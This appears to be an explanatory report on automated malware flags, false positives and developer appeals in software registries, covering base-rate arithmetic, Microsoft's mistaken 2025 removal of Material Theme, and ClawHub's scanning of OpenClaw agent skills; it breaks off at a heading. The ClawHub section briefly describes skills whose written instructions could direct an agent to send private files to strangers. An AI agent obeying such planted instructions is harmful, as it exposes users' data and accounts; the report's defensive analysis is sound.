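# Disputes over automated safety flags: appeals, popularity and due process for software developers

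## What an automated safety flag is and what it means to contest one

App stores, extension marketplaces and software registries receive more submissions than their staff could read, so the companies and foundations that run them use automated tools to look for malicious code and rule violations. An automated safety flag is a result from such a tool indicating that an item may be harmful or may break the rules, whether or not the platform acts on it. The items range from phone apps to skills, which are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with code, that give an AI agent a method for doing a task. A registry is a catalogue from which people install such items, such as PyPI, the main registry for the Python programming language, and npm, its counterpart for JavaScript.

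The tools sometimes flag an item that is harmless or within the rules (a false positive) and sometimes let a harmful one through (a false negative). A developer who thinks a flag is wrong can appeal, which means asking the platform to reconsider its decision about an item or an account. Contestation includes appeals as well as requests for a rescan, complaints to an outside dispute body, lawsuits and public pressure. Google says that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off its Play store and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Its announcement gives no figure for mistaken decisions.

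### From upload to verdict

On most platforms, a developer uploads an item, tools scan it and return a verdict, the platform acts on the verdict, and the developer may appeal. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) describes the first stages for extensions to its code editor, VS Code. Several antivirus engines scan each upload, and a detection blocks it immediately. Microsoft scans the item again shortly after publication, because antivirus databases can lag behind new malware, and periodically rescans the whole catalogue. It also runs each extension in a sandbox, an isolated machine where malicious behaviour can do no damage. Security engineers examine anything the rescans or the sandbox flag before Microsoft removes it, but the company describes no such check for uploads that the first scan blocks. By June 2025, Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions that year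 for malicious code and removed 110.

The tools differ in what they look at. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) explains that signature matching compares a file with known malware, for instance by checking its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) against a blocklist. This method rarely errs on known malware, but it misses new samples even when they closely resemble old ones. Static analysis looks for suspicious patterns in the code without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the code in a sandbox and records what it does. Some tools add a statistical classifier trained on past malware.

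Review by a language model is a newer method. ClawHub, the registry of skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, sends each skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where a model reads the whole bundle and summarises what the code does. OpenClaw automatically approves skills that receive a "benign" verdict and puts a warning on suspicious ones.

All these methods have trouble telling harmless programs from malicious ones because both call the same functions. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a JavaScript function that runs system commands. Build scripts need it, and so do programs that give an attacker control of the machine. The study ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages and found that each tool's errors followed from how it dealt with this ambiguity. Packj, in its static mode, flags any package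 that calls one of 56 sensitive functions. It caught 98.7% of the malware but also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages (about 86%). GENIE requires much stricter evidence. For example, one of its rules flags a package only if at least three kinds of system data flow to the same web destination. GENIE's flags were almost always right, but it missed more than half of the malware.

Language models do not remove the problem, and much depends on how the tool's designers use them. Two of the tools ran the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but one found 44% of the malware and the other, IntelGuard, found 94%. IntelGuard gave the model known malware for comparison, while the weaker tool prompted it to challenge its own suspicions.

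Even within a single scanner, some flags are much more reliable than others. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a manual check of a static scanner that looks for security weaknesses, not malware, in servers that connect AI models to outside tools. Overall, 56% of the scanner's findings were correct. Findings that a narrow pattern in the text could settle were correct 79% to 93% of the time, compared with 17% to 24% for findings that depended on how the program later used a value. A developer who is told only that the scanner flagged their code can't tell which kind of finding they need to answer.

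### What the platform can do about a flag

The mildest response is a warning label, which leaves the item available. A hold hides or blocks the item until somebody has reviewed it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that the registry built one because its administrators' main tool against reported malware had been complete removal, which was nearly irreversible. Quarantine stops people from installing a project and stops its owner from changing it, and an administrator can lift it. Between August and the end of December 2024, the administrators quarantined about 140 projects that outsiders had reported. They released one and removed the others. The released project had contained obfuscated code (code deliberately made hard to read), which PyPI forbids, and its owner fixed it, so the release is not evidence of a false positive.

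Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* describes a longer series of penalties for browser extensions. Google rejects a new submission that breaks the rules but leaves any published version in place. For a minor violation in a published extension, it sends a warning and typically allows 7 to 30 days for a fix. For a more serious violation, it removes the extension from the store immediately and tells the developer which policy was at issue. If the developer doesn't fix the problem within several weeks, Chrome disables the extension on users' machines, though users can turn it back on.

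Google treats malware differently. It removes the extension, disables it on every device with no option to re-enable it, and may permanently suspend the developer's account. It emails the developer if it suspends the account, but it sends no notice of the removal and withholds the details to limit further harm by the same developers. This policy makes sense against a real attacker, but it means that a developer wrongly flagged for malware receives the least information about the most serious accusation on the list.

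The last stage is the appeal. Google's *A smarter, faster appeals process* (2026) describes how Google moved Chrome appeals into the developer's dashboard and tied each one to a single enforcement decision. The system blocks duplicate appeals, and a developer with a suspended account must deal with the suspension before appealing a decision about an individual extension. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* explains that ClawHub also lets an item's owner request a rescan with a typed command. A rescan runs the tools on the item again, which helps if the developer has changed something or the tools have improved, but helps much less if the tools misread the item the first time.

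### Why rare harm makes false positives common

Suppose a registry receives 100,000 submissions, of which 1% are malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious items and flags 2% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good scanner. It would flag 950 of the 1,000 malicious items and 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, would be 950 out of 2,930, or 32%. About two-thirds of its flags would therefore be wrong, even though it passes 98% of harmless submissions.

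In general, let *p* be the share of submissions that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious items that the tool catches, and *f* the share of harmless items that it flags. Then:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, precision depends far more on *f* than on *d*. If the scanner in the example caught every malicious item, precision would rise only to 34%. If it flagged 0.2% of harmless items instead of 2%, precision would rise to 83%.

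Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, call it unsuitable when one class of item greatly outnumbers the other. The invented scanner gives the correct verdict on about 98% of submissions, but a tool that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99%.

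Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all 20 could flag only one innocent record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. He expected that if many alarms were false, the person on duty would learn to ignore them.

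The same arithmetic applies to PyPI. In 2022 it received about 20,000 releases a week, and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages a week. At those rates, if a tool caught every malicious package but also flagged 0.1% of harmless releases, it would raise about 20 false alerts a week, and about half of its alerts would be false. Vu and colleagues learned in interviews that an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. The tools they tested flagged at least 15% of harmless packages, which would mean about 3,000 false alerts a week at PyPI's volume. By then, PyPI had switched off a scanning pilot it had started in 2020.

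Detectors have improved since. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tuned their detector to flag about 0.1% of harmless packages and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, a precision of about 53%. *MalGuard* (2025) reports better precision for its detector, which flagged 144 of 64,348 newly uploaded packages, 113 of them correctly. Of the 31 mistakes, 25 were test demos and the rest were pranks, including one that only displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. The reviewers examined only the flagged packages, so the trial cannot show how much malware the detector missed. Flags of this quality are useful to a person who checks each one, since a handful a day takes minutes. They are poor grounds for automatic removal, because on the first detector's figures nearly half the removals would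 hit harmless packages.

Most of the much higher precision figures in circulation come from test sets in which malware is common. In the npm study by Guo and colleagues, 47% of the packages were malicious. IntelGuard, the best tool in that study, reached a precision of 98%, with 108 false positives among the 7,288 harmless packages, a rate of about 1.5%. If one submission in 100 were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of 39%. At one in 1,000, roughly the rate implied by the PyPI figures, it would be 6%. These estimates are probably too low, because the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which set off more false alarms than packages picked at random, but precision would still be lower than in the test when malware is this rare.

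Lists of confirmed malware contain false positives too. Before the test, three experts re-examined 7,787 package versions that earlier datasets or security advisories had recorded as malicious. They removed 1,367 (18%) in which fewer than two of them could find a recognisable malicious action.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms that publish anything about appeals tend to publish a reversal rate, the share of decided appeals in which they changed the original decision. This rate depends on who appeals, so it doesn't measure the share of flags that were wrong. The two columns illustrate this with the invented registry's 2,930 flags. Both assume that the platform removes every flagged item and that its reviewers never make a mistake, so every wronged developer who appeals wins and every attacker who appeals loses. Only the mix of people who appeal differs between them.

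| | Mostly wronged developers appeal | Mostly attackers appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the 1,980 wronged developers | 990 (half) | 198 (a tenth) |
| Appeals by the 950 attackers | 190 (a fifth) | 570 (three fifths) |
| Decided appeals | 1,180 | 768 |
| Reversal rate | 84% | 26% |
| Share of all flags that were wrong | 68% | 68% |

Both columns are plausible. A company whose income depends on an app will appeal, and an attacker with spare accounts may not bother. But a hobbyist may give up on a free extension if the form is long, while an attacker may file appeals by script. The design of the form therefore affects who appeals. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a process that required more effort from banned members of online communities before a moderator saw their appeals, and it discouraged insincere appeals. If a software platform introduced a similar process, its reversal rate could rise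 without any change to its scanner.

Legal scholars call this a selection effect. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes, because some are more likely to settle than others. According to Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, research has largely confirmed this. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions, has found only modest support. So there is no natural reversal rate, 50% or otherwise, against which to judge a platform.

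Successful appeals still give a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta. Each one is a removal that the platform has conceded was wrong, however many other people never appealed. In the table, 990 reversals show that at least 990 flags were wrong, and 198 show that at least 198 were. Both bounds are correct, though the real number is 1,980. The paper gives the example of a platform that makes a million removals, promises that no more than 3% will be wrong, and then reverses 47,000. At least 4.7% were wrong, so the platform missed its target. That conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill.

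The bound holds only if the second reviewer judges the same evidence under the same rules, so a developer who deletes the offending code and gets back into the store does not count. "Wrong" here means wrong by the platform's own standard, and if the scanner misapplies a rule and the reviewers make the same error, they will uphold its mistakes. A small number of reversals therefore does not prove that the flags are accurate. To use the bound, an outsider needs the number of reversals and the number of removals they came from, and the percentage of appeals that succeeded gives neither. These limits apply to the reversal rates published by Apple and the platforms covered by European law.

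### What a fair procedure contains

A flag can be wrong, and the platform's own statistics may not reveal the mistake, so it matters whether an individual developer can get it corrected. Five elements recur in accounts of fair procedure, though their legal and philosophical justification is a separate question.

First, the developer receives notice that the platform has acted, and against which item. The developer then receives reasons, meaning the rule at issue and the facts that show a violation. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give these in a statement of reasons. Reasons help more when they are detailed. Google's notices to Chrome developers carry codes such as "Yellow Zinc", for missing or insufficient metadata, which identify the policy but may not make the specific fault clear.

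The developer also needs a chance to answer. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* explains that if a reviewer accuses a developer of requesting an unused permission, the developer can appeal and explain how the extension uses it. Such an explanation can show the code's purpose, which a scanner has trouble inferring. The fourth element is a reviewer who had no part in the original decision, either from the platform's own staff or from outside. In a conversation published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Paddy Leerssen describes the dispute bodies that European law provides, which are independent of the platforms but cannot bind them. The last element is a remedy. A successful appeal should restore the item, but if the platform has also disabled copies on users' machines or closed the account, restoring the listing alone leaves much of the damage in place.

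### Why developers point to their users

Developers who contest a flag often cite their software's popularity. After Google removed a Chrome extension called My Location Guard, its developer appealed for a manual review in a post titled *My Location Guard Extension removed for “spamming activity”*. The developer reported that, in their own surveys, about 80% of respondents were satisfied, and that many people relied on the extension for work and study.

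Platforms have encouraged people to rely on popularity signals, which are public counts or scores that people read as a sign of quality. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* lists ratings and reviews first among the things to check when judging an extension's reliability, and the company's marketplace team also advises users to consider install counts. OpenClaw lists stars and downloads among the signals to inspect before installing a skill. A developer who cites these signals in an appeal is using evidence that the platform recommended to its customers.

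The argument conflates a claim about probability with a claim about stakes. The probability claim is that a widely used item is unlikely to be malicious, because somebody would have noticed. Guo and colleagues used this reasoning to choose heavily downloaded npm packages as their harmless examples. They also noted that popular packages set off more false alarms because their code is larger and more varied. If both points hold, there is more reason to doubt a flag on a popular package. But the researchers assumed the popular packages were safe and checked only that none appeared in two databases of known malware. The reasoning also fails if the developer bought the downloads, or if the item became malicious after gaining its users.

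A wrongful removal hurts more people when more people use the item, which is a good reason to review flags on popular items quickly. But popularity isn't evidence that a flag is wrong, and if the flag is right, more users means more people are exposed. Google says that every Chrome submission goes through the same review system regardless of the number of active users.

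## Material Theme: a popular editor extension removed by mistake

Material Theme is an extension that changes the colours of VS Code, and one of the most popular themes on the Visual Studio Marketplace. In late February 2025, Microsoft removed it from the marketplace as suspected malware, uninstalled it from users' machines and banned its publisher, Mattia Astorino. About two weeks later, Microsoft restored the extension and apologised. By the company's account, this was a false positive.

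According to SC Media, the theme had 3,927,094 installs when Microsoft removed it, and all of Astorino's extensions together had 13,177,186. Many headlines gave a figure of 9 million, which combines the theme's installs with the more than 5.5 million of a companion extension, Material Theme Icons. These figures count installs rather than people, so anyone who installed both extensions is counted twice in the combined totals.

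### From removal to apology

*VS Code Material Theme is Not a Malware* (Huli, 2025) gives the fullest timeline. On the evening of 25 February, European time, a user posted a notice from VS Code that the editor had uninstalled the theme, "which was reported to be problematic". The next morning, a member of the VS Code team explained the removal on the forum Hacker News. Somebody outside Microsoft had analysed the extension and reported "multiple red flags that indicate malicious intent". Microsoft's security researchers had confirmed the report and found more suspicious code.

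Amit Assaraf and Itay Kruk of ExtensionTotal, a service that scans VS Code extensions, wrote in a post on the site of the security company Koi (2025) that the theme contained malware, apparently from a compromised dependency (third-party code included in the extension). Around midnight on 26 February, Microsoft started a public list of removed packages. It said it had removed the theme because of heavily obfuscated code and "unreasonable dependencies", including a utility for starting other programs.

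The accusation spread quickly. A security alert on the website of ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, repeated the claim that the extensions contained malicious code and listed them as indicators of compromise, the traces that security staff search for on their machines.

On 28 February, Astorino opened an issue on the marketplace's public GitHub page, asking Microsoft to review his source code, restore his account and extensions, and apologise publicly. On 7 March, Microsoft took Material Theme off the list of removed packages. On 12 March, Scott Hanselman, Microsoft's vice president for developer community, replied in the issue. "False positives suck, and it hurts when it happens," he wrote. He said Microsoft had "mistakenly flagged" the account and the extensions were safe.

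Sources differ on when Microsoft imposed the ban. Huli writes that Microsoft first removed only the two extensions, and banned the whole account after Astorino repeatedly re-uploaded the theme under new names. But Microsoft had already said on Hacker News, about 14 hours after the first user's message, that it had banned him and removed everything he had published. If the re-uploads caused the ban, he must have made them within those hours.

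### What the tools did and what people did

Software flagged the theme first, while Assaraf and Kruk were running AI-powered scanners over the marketplace, according to a BleepingComputer article reposted by Digitpatrox as *Microsoft apologizes for removing VSCode extensions used by millions*. The Microsoft employee on Hacker News described a "deep security analysis" by a member of the community. Both descriptions could be accurate if the researchers examined the code after their scanner flagged it, but it is unclear how much of the analysis a person did.

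In its first statement, Microsoft credited its security researchers with confirming the outside report. In the apology, Hanselman wrote that the themes had "fired off multiple malware detection indicators inside Microsoft" and that "our investigation came to the wrong conclusion". He did not say whether those alarms came before or after the outside report. The scan that Microsoft runs on every upload had evidently let the theme through, and Astorino said that the suspect dependency had passed every check since 2016.

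In a statement quoted in t3.gg's *Mattia Astorino (equinusocio) Is Dangerous*, Astorino blamed the removal on a YouTube video that he said had persuaded people to report his extensions as viruses. Microsoft mentioned only one report and said the removal was unrelated to a dispute over the theme's licence.

Microsoft's reviewers decided to block Material Theme, and they were wrong. VS Code then removed it automatically, as it does with any installed extension that Microsoft puts on its block list. The mistake weakens the case for the usual remedy for unreliable scanners, which is to have a person check each flag before the platform acts. The reviewers started from an accusation of malware and looked at code that was hard to read, so they probably saw the same warning signs as the scanner and had little that could rule malware out.

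### Why the code looked malicious

A colour theme doesn't need to run code. Assaraf and Kruk argued that themes should consist of static JSON data files, so they treated any code in one as suspicious. The worry is reasonable because, according to Microsoft's documentation, an extension has the same permissions as VS Code and can read and write files, contact servers and start other programs. But some legitimate themes do include code. In the Hacker News thread *Material Theme has been pulled from VS Code's marketplace* (2025), the developer of a commercial theme wrote that it used code to coordinate its icons and colour filters.

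The strongest ground for suspicion was that a file called release-notes.js had been obfuscated and was almost unreadable. Malware writers obfuscate code to hide what it does, but companies also do it to make their code harder to copy. Astorino said this second reason was his, because he had made the open-source theme closed and was developing a paid version. Users had noticed the change by August 2024, when somebody asked on Reddit whether the extension had been compromised. The unreadable code stayed on the marketplace for about six months before Microsoft acted. PyPI forbids obfuscated code, but the terms of use for Microsoft's marketplace did not.

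In its first report, reposted by Digitpatrox as *VSCode extensions with 9 million installs pulled over security risks*, BleepingComputer said it had decoded part of the file and found many references to usernames and passwords, but could not tell how the program used them. A program that steals passwords would contain such references, but so would any program that can log in to a server. Astorino said they came from the login code of Sanity, a service that stores text for websites and apps, which the theme had used to fetch its release notes. Huli, who had not checked the code personally, thought they probably came from a library that reads web addresses, which can include a username and password. Neither explanation involves taking anything from the user.

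The Sanity software was also the old dependency at the centre of the researchers' theory. Attackers do sometimes plant malware in a package that many other programs include, and the developers of those programs may not notice, but a dependency can also be years out of date without anybody having tampered with it. Astorino wrote in February that the dependency "looks compromised" and told BleepingComputer that he had not known about it. In March he said there had been "nothing malicious". His earlier remarks made the accusation more believable, but he may have been repeating what the researchers had claimed.

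Build scripts, which assemble a program before release, also use the utility for starting other programs for innocent purposes. Astorino said an old build script for converting icon images had accidentally ended up in the published version of Material Theme Icons. According to Huli, someone who decoded the code also found only a build script.

That script was in the icon set, and the entry Huli quotes from Microsoft's list also names the icon set. Assaraf and Kruk had accused the theme, and wrote that they were still investigating whether the icons contained the same dependency. Much of the public discussion treated the two extensions as one, which made it seem that there was more evidence against each than there was.

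The phrase "multiple red flags" also suggests several independent pieces of evidence. If Astorino's account is right, the flags mostly had one cause, a careless build process that packed leftover code into the extensions and then scrambled some of it. Four warning signs with a common innocent cause are much weaker evidence than four that arose separately. An example of harmful behaviour, such as the theme sending data to an attacker's server, would have settled the matter, but Huli found that nobody had published one.

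### Whether suspicion was enough

Many developers thought Microsoft was right to act, whatever Astorino intended. Part of the community had stopped trusting him before the removal. The maintainer of a popular fork (an independent copy based on the theme's earlier open-source code) accused him of deleting the project's history and threatening to sue people who reused its name or colours. The maintainer also wrote that Astorino ran the project so badly that the result was "indistinguishable from malware". A commenter on Hacker News described a familiar pattern in which a developer builds something open, waits for millions of users, closes the source and then adds malicious code. On this view, users who can't read the code have to rely on the publisher, and Astorino had given them reasons to distrust him.

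Kelly, a forum commenter, argued that a compromised dependency compromises every extension that ships it, so removal protects users even if the developer is an innocent victim. The argument is correct, but it applies only if a dependency is compromised, and Microsoft later concluded that the Material Theme extensions had been safe.

Huli defends the removal but criticises how Microsoft explained it. Huli thinks it reasonable to take down a highly suspicious extension with millions of installs before anyone has proved it harmful, but says Microsoft should have stressed that it was still investigating. A Microsoft employee spoke of "malicious intent" on the first day, and Huli doubts that everyone who heard the accusation will hear the correction.

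Uncertainty about unreadable code seems a good reason for a hold on the theme, which would have protected users while Microsoft asked Astorino for the readable source. It seems a much weaker reason to ban him and remove his other extensions, since those steps make sense only if he is probably an attacker.

Microsoft had done almost exactly that in 2018. *Event-Stream Package Security Update* (Maetzel, 2018) describes the VS Code team's response when an attacker planted malicious code in event-stream, a widely used npm package. The team scanned the whole marketplace, found 36 affected extensions, unlisted them and uninstalled them automatically. It then began notifying their developers and promised to restore each extension once it had verified an update. By June 2019, only two of the 36 were still on the block list. Microsoft treated these developers as victims of a confirmed malicious dependency,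 whereas in 2025, when a compromised dependency was only a theory, it treated the developer as the culprit.

Remote uninstalling is a severe sanction even when the platform later reverses it. Some users said on Hacker News that they could not get the theme fully off their machines, and Astorino said the removal had sent VS Code into a loop. He asked Microsoft to reinstate the lost installations along with his account. Hanselman announced that the account and the extensions were back on the marketplace, but he did not mention the copies Microsoft had deleted.

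### What Astorino could do about it

Astorino's main complaint was that nobody had contacted him. SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reports his statement that Microsoft never notified him of the ban or asked him for an explanation or the source code, either before or after it. He said he could have removed the dependency "in 30 seconds". He also pointed out that Microsoft had contacted developers who had forked the theme. On Hacker News, the VS Code employee confirmed that the team had reached out to the maintainer of the best-known fork and satisfied itself that he meant no harm. That maintainer had already offered his code for inspection, so the two cases differed, but Microsoft could have contacted Astorino too.

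Microsoft had not promised Astorino any of this. The marketplace terms that Microsoft (2025) had updated in January allowed it to remove content "without notice" and "for any reason whatsoever". They described no appeal process, limited a developer's damages to five dollars where local law allowed, and required legal claims to be brought in courts in King County, Washington.

The ban also cut off the obvious ways to ask for help, leaving Astorino with only the public issue on GitHub. In a post titled *From true VSCODE source*, he wrote that Microsoft had banned his whole account, so he could not log in to the page publishers use to contact the marketplace, and that he could find no other contact link. He published a rewritten extension, Fanny Themes, without the dependency, but Microsoft removed that too.

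### What changed Microsoft's mind

Microsoft reversed the decision without a formal appeal, because Astorino had no way to file one. New evidence may have played a part, since he had offered his source code for review and Hanselman said Microsoft had corresponded with him. Hanselman did not say what the second investigation examined.

The researchers gave a different reason for the reinstatement, writing in an update to their post that Microsoft had restored the publisher after he removed "the malicious dependency". If so, the reversal would show only that the new version was clean. Astorino did say that he had completely rewritten the extensions, but Hanselman contradicted the researchers' account by writing that the original flag was a mistake. Microsoft had good reason to defend its first decision, so its admission deserves more weight than the researchers' continued accusation, for which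 Huli could find no published evidence. Assaraf told BleepingComputer that the extension had contained malicious code but that its publisher had meant no harm, and that "Microsoft moved too fast". Microsoft published no technical report either, so outsiders have to take its word that the code was safe.

Publicity probably led Microsoft to review the case again. The theme's popularity had not convinced the first reviewers that the code was harmless, but it gave Astorino an audience. The removal had affected millions of installs, the technology press had covered it, and a vice president answered the complaint in public. The dates don't prove the link between publicity and the second review, because the publicity began on the first day. Microsoft had cleared the theme by 7 March, five days before it apologised.

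A developer without an audience has a harder time. In *VS Code Marketplace returns 500 error on sign-in*, 설 (2026) reported in March that an extension had vanished from the marketplace, signing in failed and no notice had arrived. The cause may have been a technical fault. A volunteer on the help forum eventually passed on a support email address that Microsoft had given to someone else.

### What Microsoft changed afterwards

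Hanselman promised that Microsoft would clarify its policy on obfuscated code and update its scanners and investigation process. Three months later, in its June 2025 account of marketplace security, Microsoft advised publishers to avoid obfuscation. It warned that obfuscated code, particularly in themes and icon sets, raises suspicion and can slow a review, and that readable code is much less likely to cause a false positive. Because Microsoft did not ban obfuscation, a developer who wants to protect commercial code may still use it and accept the risk. Microsoft also listed a possible future feature that would warn users when an extension contains obfuscated code. Such a warning would suit a case like Material Theme better than removal, because it reports what the scanner found.

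By then, Microsoft had removed about four-fifths of the extensions it had reviewed for malicious code that year, but it did not say how many it later restored or describe a way for publishers to appeal. Anyone who reports a suspicious extension can usually expect a reply within one business day, but Microsoft made no similar commitment to developers whose extensions it removes, either then or in its later documentation on extension security.

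The Hacker News' *VS Code Adds 2-Hour Extension Auto-Update Delay to Limit Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that VS Code now waits two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension, which gives Microsoft and others time to catch a malicious update. The delay would have made no difference to Material Theme, whose suspicious code was months old.

The public list of removed packages helps developers and users, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. In *VSMEx*, Zhauniarovich and Alachkar build a research dataset from that list and Microsoft's list of malicious extensions, and describe its contents as real malicious packages. A harmless extension that Microsoft never took off the list could therefore be used as an example of malware in other studies or in the training data for a new scanner.

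Discouraging obfuscation will not catch every attacker, because some don't hide what their code does. In November 2025, TechRadar reported that an extension with ransomware functions had reached the marketplace with a description stating that it "automatically zips, uploads, and encrypts files".

A formal appeal would not necessarily have helped Astorino either. In May 2026, a developer whose extensions had been flagged as malware in a scan appealed to Open VSX, the non-profit Eclipse Foundation's separate registry of extensions for VS Code and similar editors. The developer denied having published malware intentionally and asked for a manual review. Kellerman's (2026) full reply, in *Sincere appeal for manual review and recovery path*, was "We are unable to approve your appeal." The decision may well have been correct, but the reply included no specific finding that the developer could respond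 to.

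## ClawHub: scanners, AI verdicts and appeals in a registry of agent skills

On ClawHub, the registry of skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, a language model issues the verdict, whereas staff made the final decision about each disputed extension at Microsoft and Open VSX. The model also writes an explanation, so a developer can learn more about a flag than Astorino did. In mid-2026 OpenClaw released the verdicts on almost every public skill, together with the scanner results behind them.

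OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious instructions in OpenClaw skills, reports that the assistant had gained more than 141,000 stars on GitHub and that people connect it to their work chats, social media and financial accounts. When a task seems to call for a skill, OpenClaw loads the skill's instructions from a text file called SKILL.md and follows them with whatever access the user has given it. A few sentences telling it to send a private file to a stranger could therefore make a skill harmful, even if the skill contains no malicious program.

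### The malicious skills of early 2026

Attackers began using ClawHub almost as soon as it opened. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 harmful skills that researchers found on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools, and their documentation tricked people into installing malware. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count Koi raised to 824 as the registry grew.

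A few publishers accounted for a large share of this. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from a single account, whose apparently legitimate tools delivered malware. Banning that account would have done more good than judging its skills one at a time, which helps explain why OpenClaw has since attached penalties to publishers as well as skills.

VirusTotal also described a different group of skills, whose developers wrote the code quickly and with little thought for security. These can do real damage too. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) mentions an analysis that found critical flaws exposing passwords or other credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills (about 7%). A user might want a warning about either group, but a careless developer has good reason to object to a label that also covers thieves.

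OpenClaw responded in February with the VirusTotal scans, in which Google's Gemini model produced the verdicts. OpenClaw approved benign skills, put warnings on suspicious ones, immediately blocked downloads of malicious ones, and rescanned the whole active catalogue daily. It warned that the scans would miss some attacks written in ordinary language, and said it expected "some false positives initially".

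### How a skill gets its verdict

By the end of May, OpenClaw was using its own reviewer, ClawScan, to decide the verdict. Three other tools examine a new skill before ClawScan does. Static analysis checks the skill's text and code for things such as commands that delete files. VirusTotal checks the files against about 70 antivirus engines and lists of bad web addresses. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour.

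ClawScan passes all three results to an OpenAI model, along with the skill's origin and the publisher's moderation history. The model returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw presents SkillSpector's findings as advice, so they can't block a skill by themselves. SkillSpector raised 173 findings on one skill, and the model still rated it suspicious rather than malicious. By then OpenClaw had also reduced the Gemini verdict to advice.

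The reasons given to developers can be quite specific. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows an AI model's review of a skill called Clawstore, marked as suspicious with medium confidence. According to the review, the instructions broadly fitted the skill's purpose but included a software installation step that the skill had not declared. The page also names the model and suggests what a user should check. A developer can answer an objection like this by declaring or explaining the step, but a code like Chrome's "Yellow Zinc" is harder to answer.

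### How little the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, studied the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. The model classified 61.9% of them as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious. The table shows how often each scanner returned a positive result, meaning its own verdict of suspicious or malicious, for skills in each group.

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal positive | Static analysis positive | SkillSpector positive | No scanner positive |
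|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The scanners flagged fewer of the same skills than the researchers had expected. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one positive result, 29,153 (81.9%) had a positive from only one scanner, and 468 had positives from all three.

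Simple agreement is a poor way to compare such tools. VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same result on 87.42% of skills, but mostly because neither had found anything. Two unrelated tools that flagged skills at the same rates would have agreed on 86.70% by chance. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then:

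kappa = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A kappa of 0 means that two tools agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The kappa for VirusTotal and static analysis was 0.72 divided by 13.30, or 0.054. The highest for any pair was 0.082, for static analysis and SkillSpector.

These figures overstate some of the disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills while static analysis flagged less than 7%. With rates that far apart, their kappa would have been only about 0.14 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of those skills. SkillSpector's high rate also explains most of the 81.9% figure, because it was the only scanner to flag 26,527 of those 29,153 skills. Flag rates explain less of the disagreement between VirusTotal and static analysis, which flag skills at similar rates and could have reached a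 kappa of about 0.91.

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. An antivirus engine can recognise a known password stealer, but it can't judge whether a note-taking skill needs access to somebody's email. This fits the table, where VirusTotal accounts for most of the malicious verdicts and SkillSpector for most of the suspicious ones. But agreement would also be low if a scanner raised many false alarms. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no published human judgements to check the tools against.

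A developer who answers a "suspicious" verdict with a clean antivirus report has usually not addressed the complaint. In April 2026, ClawHub's page for the skill *Evolver* showed a "benign" verdict from VirusTotal and a "suspicious" one from ClawHub's own review. Evolver reads an agent's memory and logs to suggest improvements, and it can publish the results to outside services. The review found that Evolver's declared abilities matched its description, but an antivirus scan could not show whether users would want a skill with that much access.

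### What the model adds

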